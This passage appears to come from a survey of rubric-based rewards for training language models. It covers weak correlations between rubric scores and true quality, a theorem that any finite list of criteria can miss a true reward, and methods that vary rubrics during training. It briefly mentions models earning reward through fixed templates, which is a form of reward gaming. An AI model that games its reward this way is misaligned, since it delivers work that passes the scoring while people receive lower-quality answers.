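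Chen and colleagues report similar evidence from law. When judges scored legal work by rubric, their ranking had a correlation of only 0.15 with the true order of quality, versus 0.91 when they compared pieces of work directly. The survey also describes methods that keep more of the detail, for instance by crediting each criterion to the step or words that satisfied it. These methods partly answer the objection, but most rubric rewards do not use them.

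### What a finite list leaves out

*CARMO* (2024) proves a more general limit. For any finite list of criteria, there is some possible "true reward" that has zero correlation with every weighted sum of them. Even the best weighted sum then predicts that reward no better than guessing its average every time.

The proof starts by subtracting the average from each criterion and treating the results as directions in the space of all possible rewards. A list of n criteria spans at most n independent directions. If responses can differ in more ways than that, at least one direction is perpendicular to all the criteria, and a reward in that direction is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of them.

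A weighted sum can miss a quality even when the criteria in the list fully determine it. Suppose a rubric records whether a reply has a formal greeting and whether it has a formal ending, and all four combinations are equally common. If a customer only wants a consistent tone, the good replies have both or neither. Each criterion then has zero correlation with what the customer wants, and so does any weighted sum, although the two marks together determine exactly which replies are good. A different way of combining the marks would solve this case, but no way of combining them can recover a quality that no criterion records, such as sympathy.

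Chen and colleagues use the theorem first against single scores and later against fixed rubrics. Because it applies to both, it cannot show that rubrics are better. A longer list may cover more of what people value, but the theorem doesn't measure how much any particular list misses. It also proves only that a reward of this kind exists, not that real users have such preferences. Whether an omission does harm depends on whether the missing quality competes with the listed ones, as in the theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell.

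Several research groups now change the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that a fixed template earns reward less reliably. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that have become too easy with new ones based on differences between the model's current responses. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria in response to the model's errors. Ding and colleagues train a rubric writer alongside the agent and reward the writer partly for rubrics that give the agent's answers different scores.

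Methods that learn from differences between answers miss faults that every answer shares. If every answer to the worried parent buries the advice on urgent care under two thousand characters of other material, comparing the answers will not reveal the problem, and a rubric writer earns no reward for a criterion that they all fail. Finding such a fault requires a standard from outside the training loop, such as the clinicians' held-out criteria or the judgment of a parent who reads the reply.
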